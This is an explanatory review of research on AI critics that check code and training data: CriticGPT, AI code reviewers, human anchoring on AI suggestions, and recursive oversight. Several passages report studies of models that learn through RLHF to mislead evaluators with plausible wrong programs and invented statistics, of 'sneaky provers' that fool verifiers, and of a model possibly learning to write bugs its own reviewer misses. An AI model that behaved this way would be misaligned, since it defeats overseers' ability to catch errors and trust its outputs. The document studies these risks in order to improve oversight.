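Researchers outside OpenAI have since measured similar reviewers on public projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its discussion as resolved. The share resolved was 54.8% for Codex, 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot.

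The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own 52.7%, although people can resolve a discussion without changing any code. Only 18.1% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned code that didn't work properly, compared with 88.6% for Codex, so Copilot's higher rate doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs. Copilot made many suggestions about documentation and alternative ways to write the code, which developers can accept without establishing that anything is wrong.

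Unresolved comments are not all false alarms either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67, the comment was factually wrong. One developer replied that the check the reviewer wanted was already four lines above. The discussions are a small and probably unusual sample, since 93% of the unresolved comments received no reply. Developers may have judged those comments wrong, or never read them.

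### Outside measurements of missed bugs

Researchers need code with known bugs to measure what a reviewer misses. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests they belonged to and tested eight review agents on them. The best agent found only about a third of the bugs, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Yang and colleagues used a similar method with different projects and models and got much higher detection rates, so the share of bugs a reviewer misses depends heavily on the test.

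In a test on code changes whose bugs people had caught during review, Claude Opus 5 made an average of 5.8 comments per change and GPT-5.6 Sol made 2.7. Opus 5 found the known bug more often by 4.8 percentage points in the first comment and by 14 points within the first five. Most of its lead came from later comments, so a reviewer can miss bugs by being brief. The test didn't measure precision, so it's unclear how many false alarms a developer would have had to read to find those additional bugs.

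Yang and colleagues also tried prompting the reviewer to make a comprehensive list of findings and then rank them by severity. This improved detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost. The standard prompt had limited the reviewer to important findings, which may make it discard real bugs too early. Force Sampling Beam Search similarly generates more complaints than needed and then selects among them.

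*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives a more direct example of how a reviewer that reports little can miss bugs. It compared a plain review by GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that ran on GPT-5.6 and kept closely to the changed lines. The plain review found 31 vulnerabilities that Codex Security missed, and missed nine that Codex Security found. For 21 of the 31, Codex Security reported nothing. Reporting less may well spare developers false alarms on ordinary changes, but the study didn't measure that.

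The models that Yang and colleagues tested performed up to 25.5% worse on private code from two large company repositories. Reviewers could see only 22.8% of the bugs there from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files or running tests. This supports OpenAI's decision to give its reviewer access to the whole repository, but it also suggests that results from public projects overstate how many bugs a reviewer will catch inside a company.

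### Measuring both at once

Three tests from 2026 report precision and recall together. *From Static to Dynamic* tested seven models on code review in five programming languages. *OpenCodeReview* introduced a review tool and compared it with Codex and with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *PROBE* had agents search entire repositories for bugs instead of reviewing one change at a time.

| Test | Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
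|---|---|---|---|
| *From Static to Dynamic* | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 56% |
| *From Static to Dynamic* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 63% |
| *From Static to Dynamic* | Kimi K2 | 49% | 35% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Codex | 28% | 5% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| *PROBE* | Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 21% |

Within a single test, the trade-off is clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 found more problems than GPT-5.2 but was less precise. Codex was the most cautious reviewer in its comparison with Claude Code, which is consistent with its behaviour elsewhere. On the 184 pull requests of *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), Codex made 1.8 comments per request and Claude Code made 7.3. Kimi K2 had lower precision and recall than both GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a weaker model can do worse on one measure without doing better on the other.

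Numbers from different tests are hardly comparable, mainly because of how researchers decide whether a comment is right. They usually check it against a list of known problems, so a real bug that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. The list used for *OpenCodeReview* combines comments by human reviewers with model-written comments that people confirmed, but it can still be incomplete. Codex's precision was 28%, but some of the other 72% of its comments may have been right. On GitHub, people resolved more than half of Codex's comments.

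*PROBE* shows how large this uncertainty can be. Its reference list contains 755 bugs that the maintainers of five projects had fixed. Claude Opus 5 reported 1,707 problems, of which about 170 matched the list. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 reported 762 problems, with almost the same precision (9.7%) but less than half the recall (9.5%). The stronger model therefore reported more problems with no loss of measured precision. According to the paper's full title, coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix, so some of the roughly 1,540 unmatched reports may be real, unfixed bugs. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take a developer more than 250 hours.

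## How did critics enter the production of RLHF data?

OpenAI tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data in three ways. Labelers started their critiques from CriticGPT's draft, rechecked answers that had already received top ratings, and used scores to decide which answers to recheck first. In June 2024 the company said it had begun building such critics into its labeling, but it is unclear from a December 2025 account how far that work got. In a fourth use, automated checks score a model's code during training without a labeler.

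### Drafting the labeler's critique

McAleese and colleagues found that labelers who started from a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments often kept or deleted them but less often added their own. The deletions show that labelers didn't approve everything they saw. The shortage of additions is harder to interpret, because keeping a comment takes no effort and deleting one takes a moment, but adding one means finding another bug and describing it.

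Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how such differences in effort affect people who check a machine's suggestions. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer (68%, against 66% for the others). By analogy, the effort of adding a comment may have kept labelers from reporting bugs they only half suspected, some of them real and some not.

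The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules on which emissions count. A false claim about an unfamiliar Python library is more like the second kind. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while a bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. Labels made with the same critic could therefore differ depending on whom a company hires.

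### When people follow the suggestion

People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 people who labeled excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Participants chose the themes that applied to each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some worked alone, and others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested. In one version, the form had already highlighted the suggestions, which is close to how OpenAI presented CriticGPT's comments.

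Without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of those themes, depending on how the form displayed them. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't any faster.

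Agreement between annotators, usually taken as a sign of reliable labels, rose here because everyone had seen the same suggestions. GPT-4 also looked better when judged against the assisted labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its answers with those of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when they compared the same answers with those of people who had seen its suggestions.

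The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so GPT-4 may sometimes have changed people's minds for good reasons. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues had right and wrong answers, so they show more clearly when following a suggestion does harm. These results are for the sentences about which the AI was least confident:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
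|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

A critique is most like the last row, because it contains a verdict and an argument for it. Labelers who review code can at least run it, so they should depend less on the argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists critiques as one way to help human raters, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

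One remedy is to ask people for their own judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts in several languages by what they reveal about the speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made an initial choice. An expert later reviewed cases where the annotators and the model disagreed and found that the model had caught some examples the annotators had missed. Tufano and colleagues proposed the same order for code review. It would have meant more work per answer for OpenAI's labelers, who already took about 50 minutes to review a program and would then have had to go through CriticGPT's comments as well.

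### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to check answers that labelers had already rated. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT, without its search procedure, critique a large part of the ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless." When a critique reported a problem, a labeler reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the labeler decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeler rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

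The audit found hundreds of errors. The team had trained CriticGPT specifically to criticise code, but most of the answers weren't code, so some of what the model learned evidently carried over to other tasks.

The two percentages seem to show that critiques made labelers four times as good at finding errors, but they describe different sets of answers. The 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general and the 24% only to those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The critique may also have swayed the labelers who read it. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, a second labeler working alone would mark down 60 of them, and the critic reports a problem in 200. Two very different critics could then produce the same result:

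| Among the 200 reported answers | Critic picks the right answers but sways nobody | Critic picks at random but sways labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers would have marked down anyway | 48 | 12 |
| Labelers marked down because of the critique | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 48 (24%) | 48 (24%) |

The 36 answers in the last column could have real errors that labelers wouldn't notice alone, which critics are meant to catch. They could also be good answers in which the critic invented flaws and labelers believed it. OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes happens.

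OpenAI could have had other labelers rate the reported answers without seeing the critiques, to separate the effect of the critic's choice of answers from the effect of its critiques on labelers. If those labelers had also marked down 24%, the choice of answers would explain the whole difference. If they had marked down 6%, the critiques would explain it, and experts would have had to check whether the critiques were right.

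The audit is useful under either explanation, provided the new ratings are correct. If 6% of the rechecked answers deserve a much lower rating, a labeler has to recheck about 17 to find one, compared with about four if the rate is 24%. Rechecking the other three wastes the labeler's time or, if the labeler believes a false critique, introduces new errors.

Some ratings are wrong because the labeler didn't try to get them right, not because the answers were difficult. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who rated responses at random or deliberately chose the worst one. A critic could help expose such ratings even if it is no better at the task than an honest labeler.

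This kind of audit can only lower ratings, though. It reviews only top-rated answers, so it never corrects a low rating that a labeler wrongly gave to a good answer. It also leaves a high rating in place when the critic misses the answer's flaws. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the corrected ratings, the model would mainly learn to avoid the flaws that CriticGPT detects.

### Choosing what to recheck

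The critic may flag more suspicious answers than labelers can recheck. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried ranking the flagged answers with the reward model they had trained to predict how highly labelers would rate a critique. They found that starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest made labelers more likely to catch a problem and reduced the rate of hallucinated problems, but they give no figures for either effect.

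When CriticGPT wrote longer critiques, it caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. Ranking improved both measures because it changes which answers people look at, not how much the critic says about each one. However, problems remain in the answers that nobody rechecks. For example, the critic might report problems in 1,000 answers and be right about 240 of them, while labelers have time to recheck only 100. If they choose at random, they will find about 24 real problems. If half of the 100 highest-scoring critiques are right, checking those will find 50, with fewer false alarms, but the other 190 problems will stay in the data.

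The ranking also has the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model learned what labelers like in a critique, so a false critique with a high score is likely to be one that labelers find convincing.

OpenAI sent labelers the answers for which it had the most promising critiques, whereas Jain and colleagues, in their fact-checking study, sent people the sentences about which the AI was least sure. The methods differed because a person had already rated every answer at OpenAI, so a strong critique was a reason to doubt that rating. In the fact-checking study, the AI rated everything, and people took over where it was likely to be wrong.

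Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. If 45 of 50 valid runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 90%. People rated the sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. This division of labour still beat both the AI alone and people alone after the raters had become more skilled. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on data for educational AI, describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate model picks out low-confidence labels for people to redo.

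### What OpenAI has said about adoption

When OpenAI introduced CriticGPT on 27 June 2024, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models" into its RLHF labeling. It also planned to scale up the research and put it into practice. The company was well placed to do this because the experiments already used ChatGPT training data and labelers from the same pool.

On 1 December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. They were explaining why reviewing real software projects required more than CriticGPT could do. CriticGPT was evidently never deployed for that purpose, but it is unclear from the remark whether labelers used it, or a successor, to rate ChatGPT's answers.

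OpenAI doesn't say in either post how many labelers have worked with a critic, on what tasks, or for how long. It also doesn't say in the 2024 paper whether it replaced the "flawless" ratings that its audit had overturned. Its public statements show that it ran the experiments and intended to use critics in labeling, but they don't show that it ever trained a released model on critic-assisted ratings.

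A more recent report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses themselves. Their work includes making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. The steps Cox describes don't include a model-written critique.

Contractors on OpenAI projects may not use their own AI tools. An internal document obtained by Cox forbids the people who check other contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and machine translation, to write comments. It also tells them not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge whether someone used AI by the overall pattern of their work. One contractor told Cox that using AI is the quickest way to lose the job. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it hires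 experts for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI.

OpenAI could keep this ban and still give labelers a critic of its own. The ban prevents OpenAI from mistaking a model's judgment for a person's when a labeler secretly copies a chatbot's opinion. When OpenAI puts a critique in the form itself, it knows exactly what the labeler saw and can compare the result with ratings made without help. Still, the ban shows that at least some of OpenAI's labeling in 2026 depends on people forming their own opinions, which a pre-filled critique would make harder.

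### Automatic scores in place of labelers

A developer can also leave out the labeler and use a model's assessment directly as the reward. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. OpenAI wants these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they are over-sensitive, which is the opposite of its priorities for the reviewer that engineers use.

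This can work partly because a false alarm during training doesn't take up anybody's time. It may not even affect what the model learns, because reinforcement learning often depends on which of several attempts at the same task scores best. Suppose a check deducts half a point from any program that doesn't validate its input, even when the task makes validation unnecessary. If a model writes four programs and none validates its input, all four lose half a point and their ranking stays the same.

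But if one of the four does validate its input, it keeps the half point, and training favours it over an equally good program without the needless code. A consistent false alarm therefore does harm once some of the model's programs avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model over-optimised to satisfy the checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which makes later review harder.

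Training checks can also use information that a reviewer lacks. A training task can come with exact requirements, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended and will annoy developers if it objects to something they did on purpose. For these reasons, Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one system for both jobs and treat the training of reviewers as a separate task. They don't say whether the training checks write critiques or only produce scores.

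OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, so the model could also learn to write code that evades its own checks. OpenAI can't measure this directly. It compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in code by Codex and in code by people, and so far sees no sign that oversight is weakening. But this comparison could miss the problem, because if Codex learned to write bugs that the reviewer can't detect, the reviewer's comments on other bugs could be as useful as before.

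Other developers have published more detail about how such scores work. Zhang, Kambadur and colleagues (2025), at Meta, built a reward model called Critic-RM. They had a language model write critiques, filtered out the poor ones, and then trained the same model both to write critiques and to predict people's preferences. Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language models used as judges. The method needs no human-written critiques, but the model still learns to predict people's preferences, so any mistakes that labelers share remain in the training signal.

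DeepSeek went further and eventually replaced human labels with automatic ones for its proof checker. But whether a proof is valid is much less a matter of opinion than whether a reply is too flattering.

Models can already be more accurate than the people they replace, as the AI was in the fact-checking study. But Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, because developers use human judgments to train and test the AI raters, people's values change, and an advanced model might sabotage its ratings.

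### The experiment OpenAI did not run

McAleese and colleagues would have liked to train one model on ratings by labelers with a critic and another on ratings by labelers without one, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive. Instead, they assumed that labelers who catch more bugs produce better training data, and that better data produces a better model.

They also give a reason why that might be false. Critics can remove some human biases but may introduce new ones, and consistent errors in the ratings can do more damage than random ones. Suppose labelers working alone pick the better of two programs 70% of the time on every kind of task. If their mistakes are random, a reward model with enough data will learn the right preference everywhere. With a critic, they pick the better program 95% of the time on nine kinds of task out of ten, but only 20% of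 the time on the tenth, where the critic keeps raising the same false alarm. Their average accuracy rises:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

The ratings are now much more accurate overall, but the reward model learns the wrong preference on a tenth of the tasks. This would look like a success in a study that measures only how many bugs labelers catch.

A fair version of the experiment would give both groups of labelers the same time, since OpenAI could spend the money for the critic on more ratings instead. It would also need judges who had never seen the critic's comments, or tests that the programs must pass. Labelers who had used the critic might prefer the model trained with its help because the critic's comments had shaped their opinions, much as GPT-4 scored better against labels that it had influenced. A third model, trained on the critic's judgments alone, would show whether the labelers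 contributed anything.

Wang and colleagues tested the last part of this chain and found that a reward model that gave better reasons also led to a better-performing model. Their experiment changed how the reward model learned, but not how much help labelers received. McAleese and colleagues also noted that few long-term studies of oversight in production had tracked both labelers' productivity and the final model's quality.

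## When do critics fail to help?

Critics don't help when a flaw is too hard for them to find or explain, or when people accept their comments without checking them. A critic can also share blind spots with the model it reviews, and training a model to win people's approval can make its mistakes harder to see. OpenAI ran into such a failure while developing CriticGPT.

### An experiment with programming contests

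Most of the research on CriticGPT assumes that labelers who catch more bugs give better ratings. McAleese and colleagues tested this more directly with programming contest problems, which come with tests that show whether a solution is right. They paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and asked labelers which was correct. The labelers had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions slightly improved the labelers' accuracy, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

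The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model that wrote one critique of each solution, without the later search procedure. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was too little computation. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the labelers, so the team had to generate many solutions to get each pair, and some of the wrong ones looked convincing.

If a critique of a contest solution had a 5% chance of naming the bug, thirty independent critiques would have a 79% chance of naming it at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). But they would also make many false claims about both solutions, and somebody would have to pick out the true claim. The team didn't study in any depth whether giving the critic more computation would have helped.

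Later work on mathematical proofs suggests that a model can find flaws in its own work. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had DeepSeekMath-V2 check each of its candidate proofs 64 times. The model kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had passed. The proofs of fully solved problems passed every check, and for the other problems the model typically identified the real gaps in its proofs.

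The results for OpenAI's 2025 code reviewer show that a critic doesn't always need that much computation. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that one is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen checks. But a wrong contest solution may fail on only one obscure input, which makes those checks much harder to choose.

The contest rules also removed one of the main advantages of reviewing code, which is that a labeler can run the program to confirm a reported bug in seconds. These labelers had to check by reading, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary code review. McAleese and colleagues still think the experiment is worth repeating with better critics, because labelers' accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, leaving a lot of room for help.

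### Flaws that don't fit in a comment

CriticGPT quotes a passage and comments on it, which works best when the bug is in one place. Suppose one part of a shop's program rounds each price to the nearest cent, and another part adds up the prices and applies a discount. Each part looks right on its own, but some totals are a cent off because the program rounds too early. To point out this bug, a critic has to explain how the two parts interact, and a labeler has to follow the explanation.

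Some judgments are hard to explain. Recchia and colleagues give the example of next-word prediction. A language model may correctly rate one word as the most likely but be unable to describe all the patterns behind that judgment. If training rewards it for convincing a judge, it may earn more reward by arguing for a word that is easier to defend. A critic could likewise learn to report flaws that are easy to explain and leave out more important ones, which is one way a discriminator–critique gap could arise.

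McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange, such as a debate, in which a model can explain the problem. Jain and colleagues tried a short version of debate in their fact-checking study. Raters saw two AI-written analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The analyses didn't mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they also didn't help when it was right.

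The raters may have ignored the arguments for both sides, since these contained twice as much text as what any other version of the assistant wrote. The experiment was also a weak test of debate, because neither side could reply to the other and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

### FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues' collection of difficult answers that experts have checked, contains more than 2,600 solutions and arguments:

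| Material | Size | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 319 answers | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| Graduate-level science | 396 solutions | A model drafted them and experts made most of them subtler |
| University-level mathematics and science | 190 solutions | A model inserted them and the researchers checked them |
| Python programs | 1,296 arguments about 648 programs | GPT-4 argued both that each program was right and that it was wrong |
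| Surgery, US law and Lojban | 452 arguments with 4,843 sentences | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers |

The experts included practising doctors, licensed attorneys and a former chair of the committee that defines the Lojban language. Of the 20 people who checked the science solutions, 17 had a PhD in a relevant field.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, the newest of them from spring 2025. Each model had to say whether a solution was correct and, if it wasn't, what was wrong with it. Another model then compared its explanation with the experts'. These are the shares of flaws that the best model and a human expert (three for surgery) identified:

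| Material | Best model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| US law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for bad reasons | 40% | 26% |

The last row matters most for critics of critics. An argument can correctly conclude that a program is broken and still blame the wrong line. Models and people often missed such errors, apparently because the correct conclusion made the reasoning look sound. The low scores may be partly due to disagreement among the experts, who often described the errors in these arguments differently.

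The science solutions had no human comparison. Instead, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked where the first error was. Its answer matched the experts' 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without the correct solution. So critics could find some of the errors they miss if they had the correct solution, which in practice they usually don't.

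Many of the flaws are artificial and may differ from those that a model would produce if it had learned to deceive. The best models also matched or beat the experts on most of the material, so it is less useful for testing whether critics help experts. Recchia and colleagues suggest using weaker models in place of the human judge.

### Trusting the critic too much

The medical part of FindTheFlaws also shows that a fluent answer can easily sway an expert. It used questions chosen so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. Clinicians answered each question themselves and then assessed GPT-4's answer. They could search the internet, and they took a median of 29 minutes.

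One clinician went through all 319 questions and agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did rather poorly on this set. On the remaining questions, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, while agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. Nine other clinicians, who split the same questions between them, showed no significant change. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the later questions may have been easier, but it suggests that knowing how often a model is wrong helps some people and not others.

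General warnings may do little to stop people from relying too much on an AI. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the interface displayed warnings in several places that the AI's evidence and summaries could be misleading, but raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still tended to repeat its mistakes. Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better.

A critic of code can also offer evidence that a labeler can test, such as "run it on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and you get 3", instead of only claiming that "this function mishandles even-length lists". None of these studies compared the two kinds of critique, so we can only guess that such evidence helps with code. Any benefit may also fade with practice, as it did for the fact-checkers.

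People can also trust a critic too much when it doesn't report anything. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Suppose 20% of code changes contain a serious bug, and a careful human reviewer catches half of those. The table shows how many changes still contain a bug after review, assuming that human and AI reviewers miss bugs independently:

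| Who reviews the code | AI catches 60% of bugs | AI catches 40% of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 10% | 10% |
| AI, then a careful human | 4% | 6% |
| AI, and the human trusts a clean review | 8% | 12% |

An AI reviewer that catches 40% of bugs is useful to people who keep looking and harmful to people who stop.

### When the critic and the author miss the same things

The calculation above assumes that the two reviewers miss different bugs. That assumption is least likely to hold when a model reviews its own work, as OpenAI's does. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human-written code, and the difference grew as the reviewer's thinking budget shrank.

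The model may have trouble detecting its own kind of mistake, or the bugs that remain in Codex's code may be harder to find. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Still, when OpenAI compared how often the reviewer found problems worth fixing in everyday use, it judged the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code.

Using another company's model as the critic may help, since Lu and colleagues found that models gain more from checking other models' solutions than their own. But models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture,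 and between more accurate models. Some of this correlation may arise because one wrong option is closer to the truth, so good models are more likely to choose it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

The overlap may extend to different kinds of systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher reasoning settings. The models may share blind spots, but the human graders may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the "errors" would be reasonable readings of the criteria.

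Overlap greatly reduces the value of a second critic. If two critics each miss 30% of bugs independently, both miss 9%. If the second critic misses 80% of the bugs that the first one missed, then

share missed by both = 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

These studies measured answers and grades instead of written critiques, so they don't show how large the overlap is for critics of code. They suggest that adding critics will help less than a simple calculation predicts, and that people remain useful if they make different mistakes, even if they make more.

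### Does training for approval hide errors?

RLHF can also make a critic's job harder by changing the kinds of mistakes a model makes. A model rewarded for answers people like could learn to be right more often, or to be wrong in ways people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two open 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards.

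One model answered questions about long passages, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs for contest-style problems, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code. The researchers compared people's judgments before and after RLHF:

| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
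| Reading questions, reward model for general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

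Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test that a student wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that looked authoritative.

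The reward for programs was a rough substitute for human approval. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. It chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Still, part of the result may be specific to training on two easy tests.

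When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. It also supports OpenAI's reason for building critics, which is that ratings that reflect more of the real errors should leave models less to exploit. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't test a critic. They point out that most research on assisting evaluators hadn't used subtle, misleading errors, and name the 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues as an exception.

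A critic trained for approval could go wrong in the same way, by learning to raise false alarms that labelers find convincing.

### Critics of critics

One remedy is to have a second critic check the first. McAleese and colleagues call critiques only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and they didn't know when a further step would be worthwhile. Shao and colleagues took that step for mathematical proofs when they trained a second model to check the problems that their verifier listed. The second model's rating became one factor in the verifier's reward:

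reward = correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

If the verifier correctly gives a proof a score of 0 but invents the errors, the accuracy is 1 and the quality is 0, so the reward falls from 1 to 0. The second model's job is easier than the verifier's because it only has to check the listed problems, not find new ones. So it is good at removing false alarms, but it can't catch a flaw that no analysis mentions.

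Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether checking a critique is also easier for people. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions. Some worked alone, some compared two other people's answers before choosing one, and some also saw two such comparisons. The last column of the table shows a majority vote among people who had compared two answers, which took about the same total effort as the method in the column before it.

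| Questions | Working alone | Comparing two answers | Also seeing two comparisons | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every step, but so did the amount of work behind each answer. The extra level of criticism was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote on average, or about one question in each set of 64. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling more people's work.

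The results were also mixed when a model wrote the answers and critiques. On hard mathematics questions, people alone were right 43.8% of the time. They reached 68.8% with two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 70.3% with critiques of those answers, and 65.6% with a further level of critiques. On a hard English test, people alone were right 34.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% with the answers, 64.1% with critiques, and 71.9% with the further level. Seeing the model's answers helped people a great deal, but adding levels of critique had no consistent effect.

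The smaller models in the study were poor at checking themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B compared a right answer with a wrong one, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. These models predate most of the training methods that have since improved critics, but the second figure shows why another layer of checking by the same model may not help, because if every answer contains the same mistake, nothing in the discussion points to it.

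### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train the model that writes the answers to make checking easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI. McAleese and Leike, who also worked on CriticGPT, were among the authors. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
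2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which become new training material for the verifier.

The verifier has to be small because it stands in for a person less capable than the prover. During training on grade-school maths problems, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person took part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so whatever fooled the small model also fooled people. A model that can anticipate a checker can make its errors easier or harder to see, depending on what the developer rewards.

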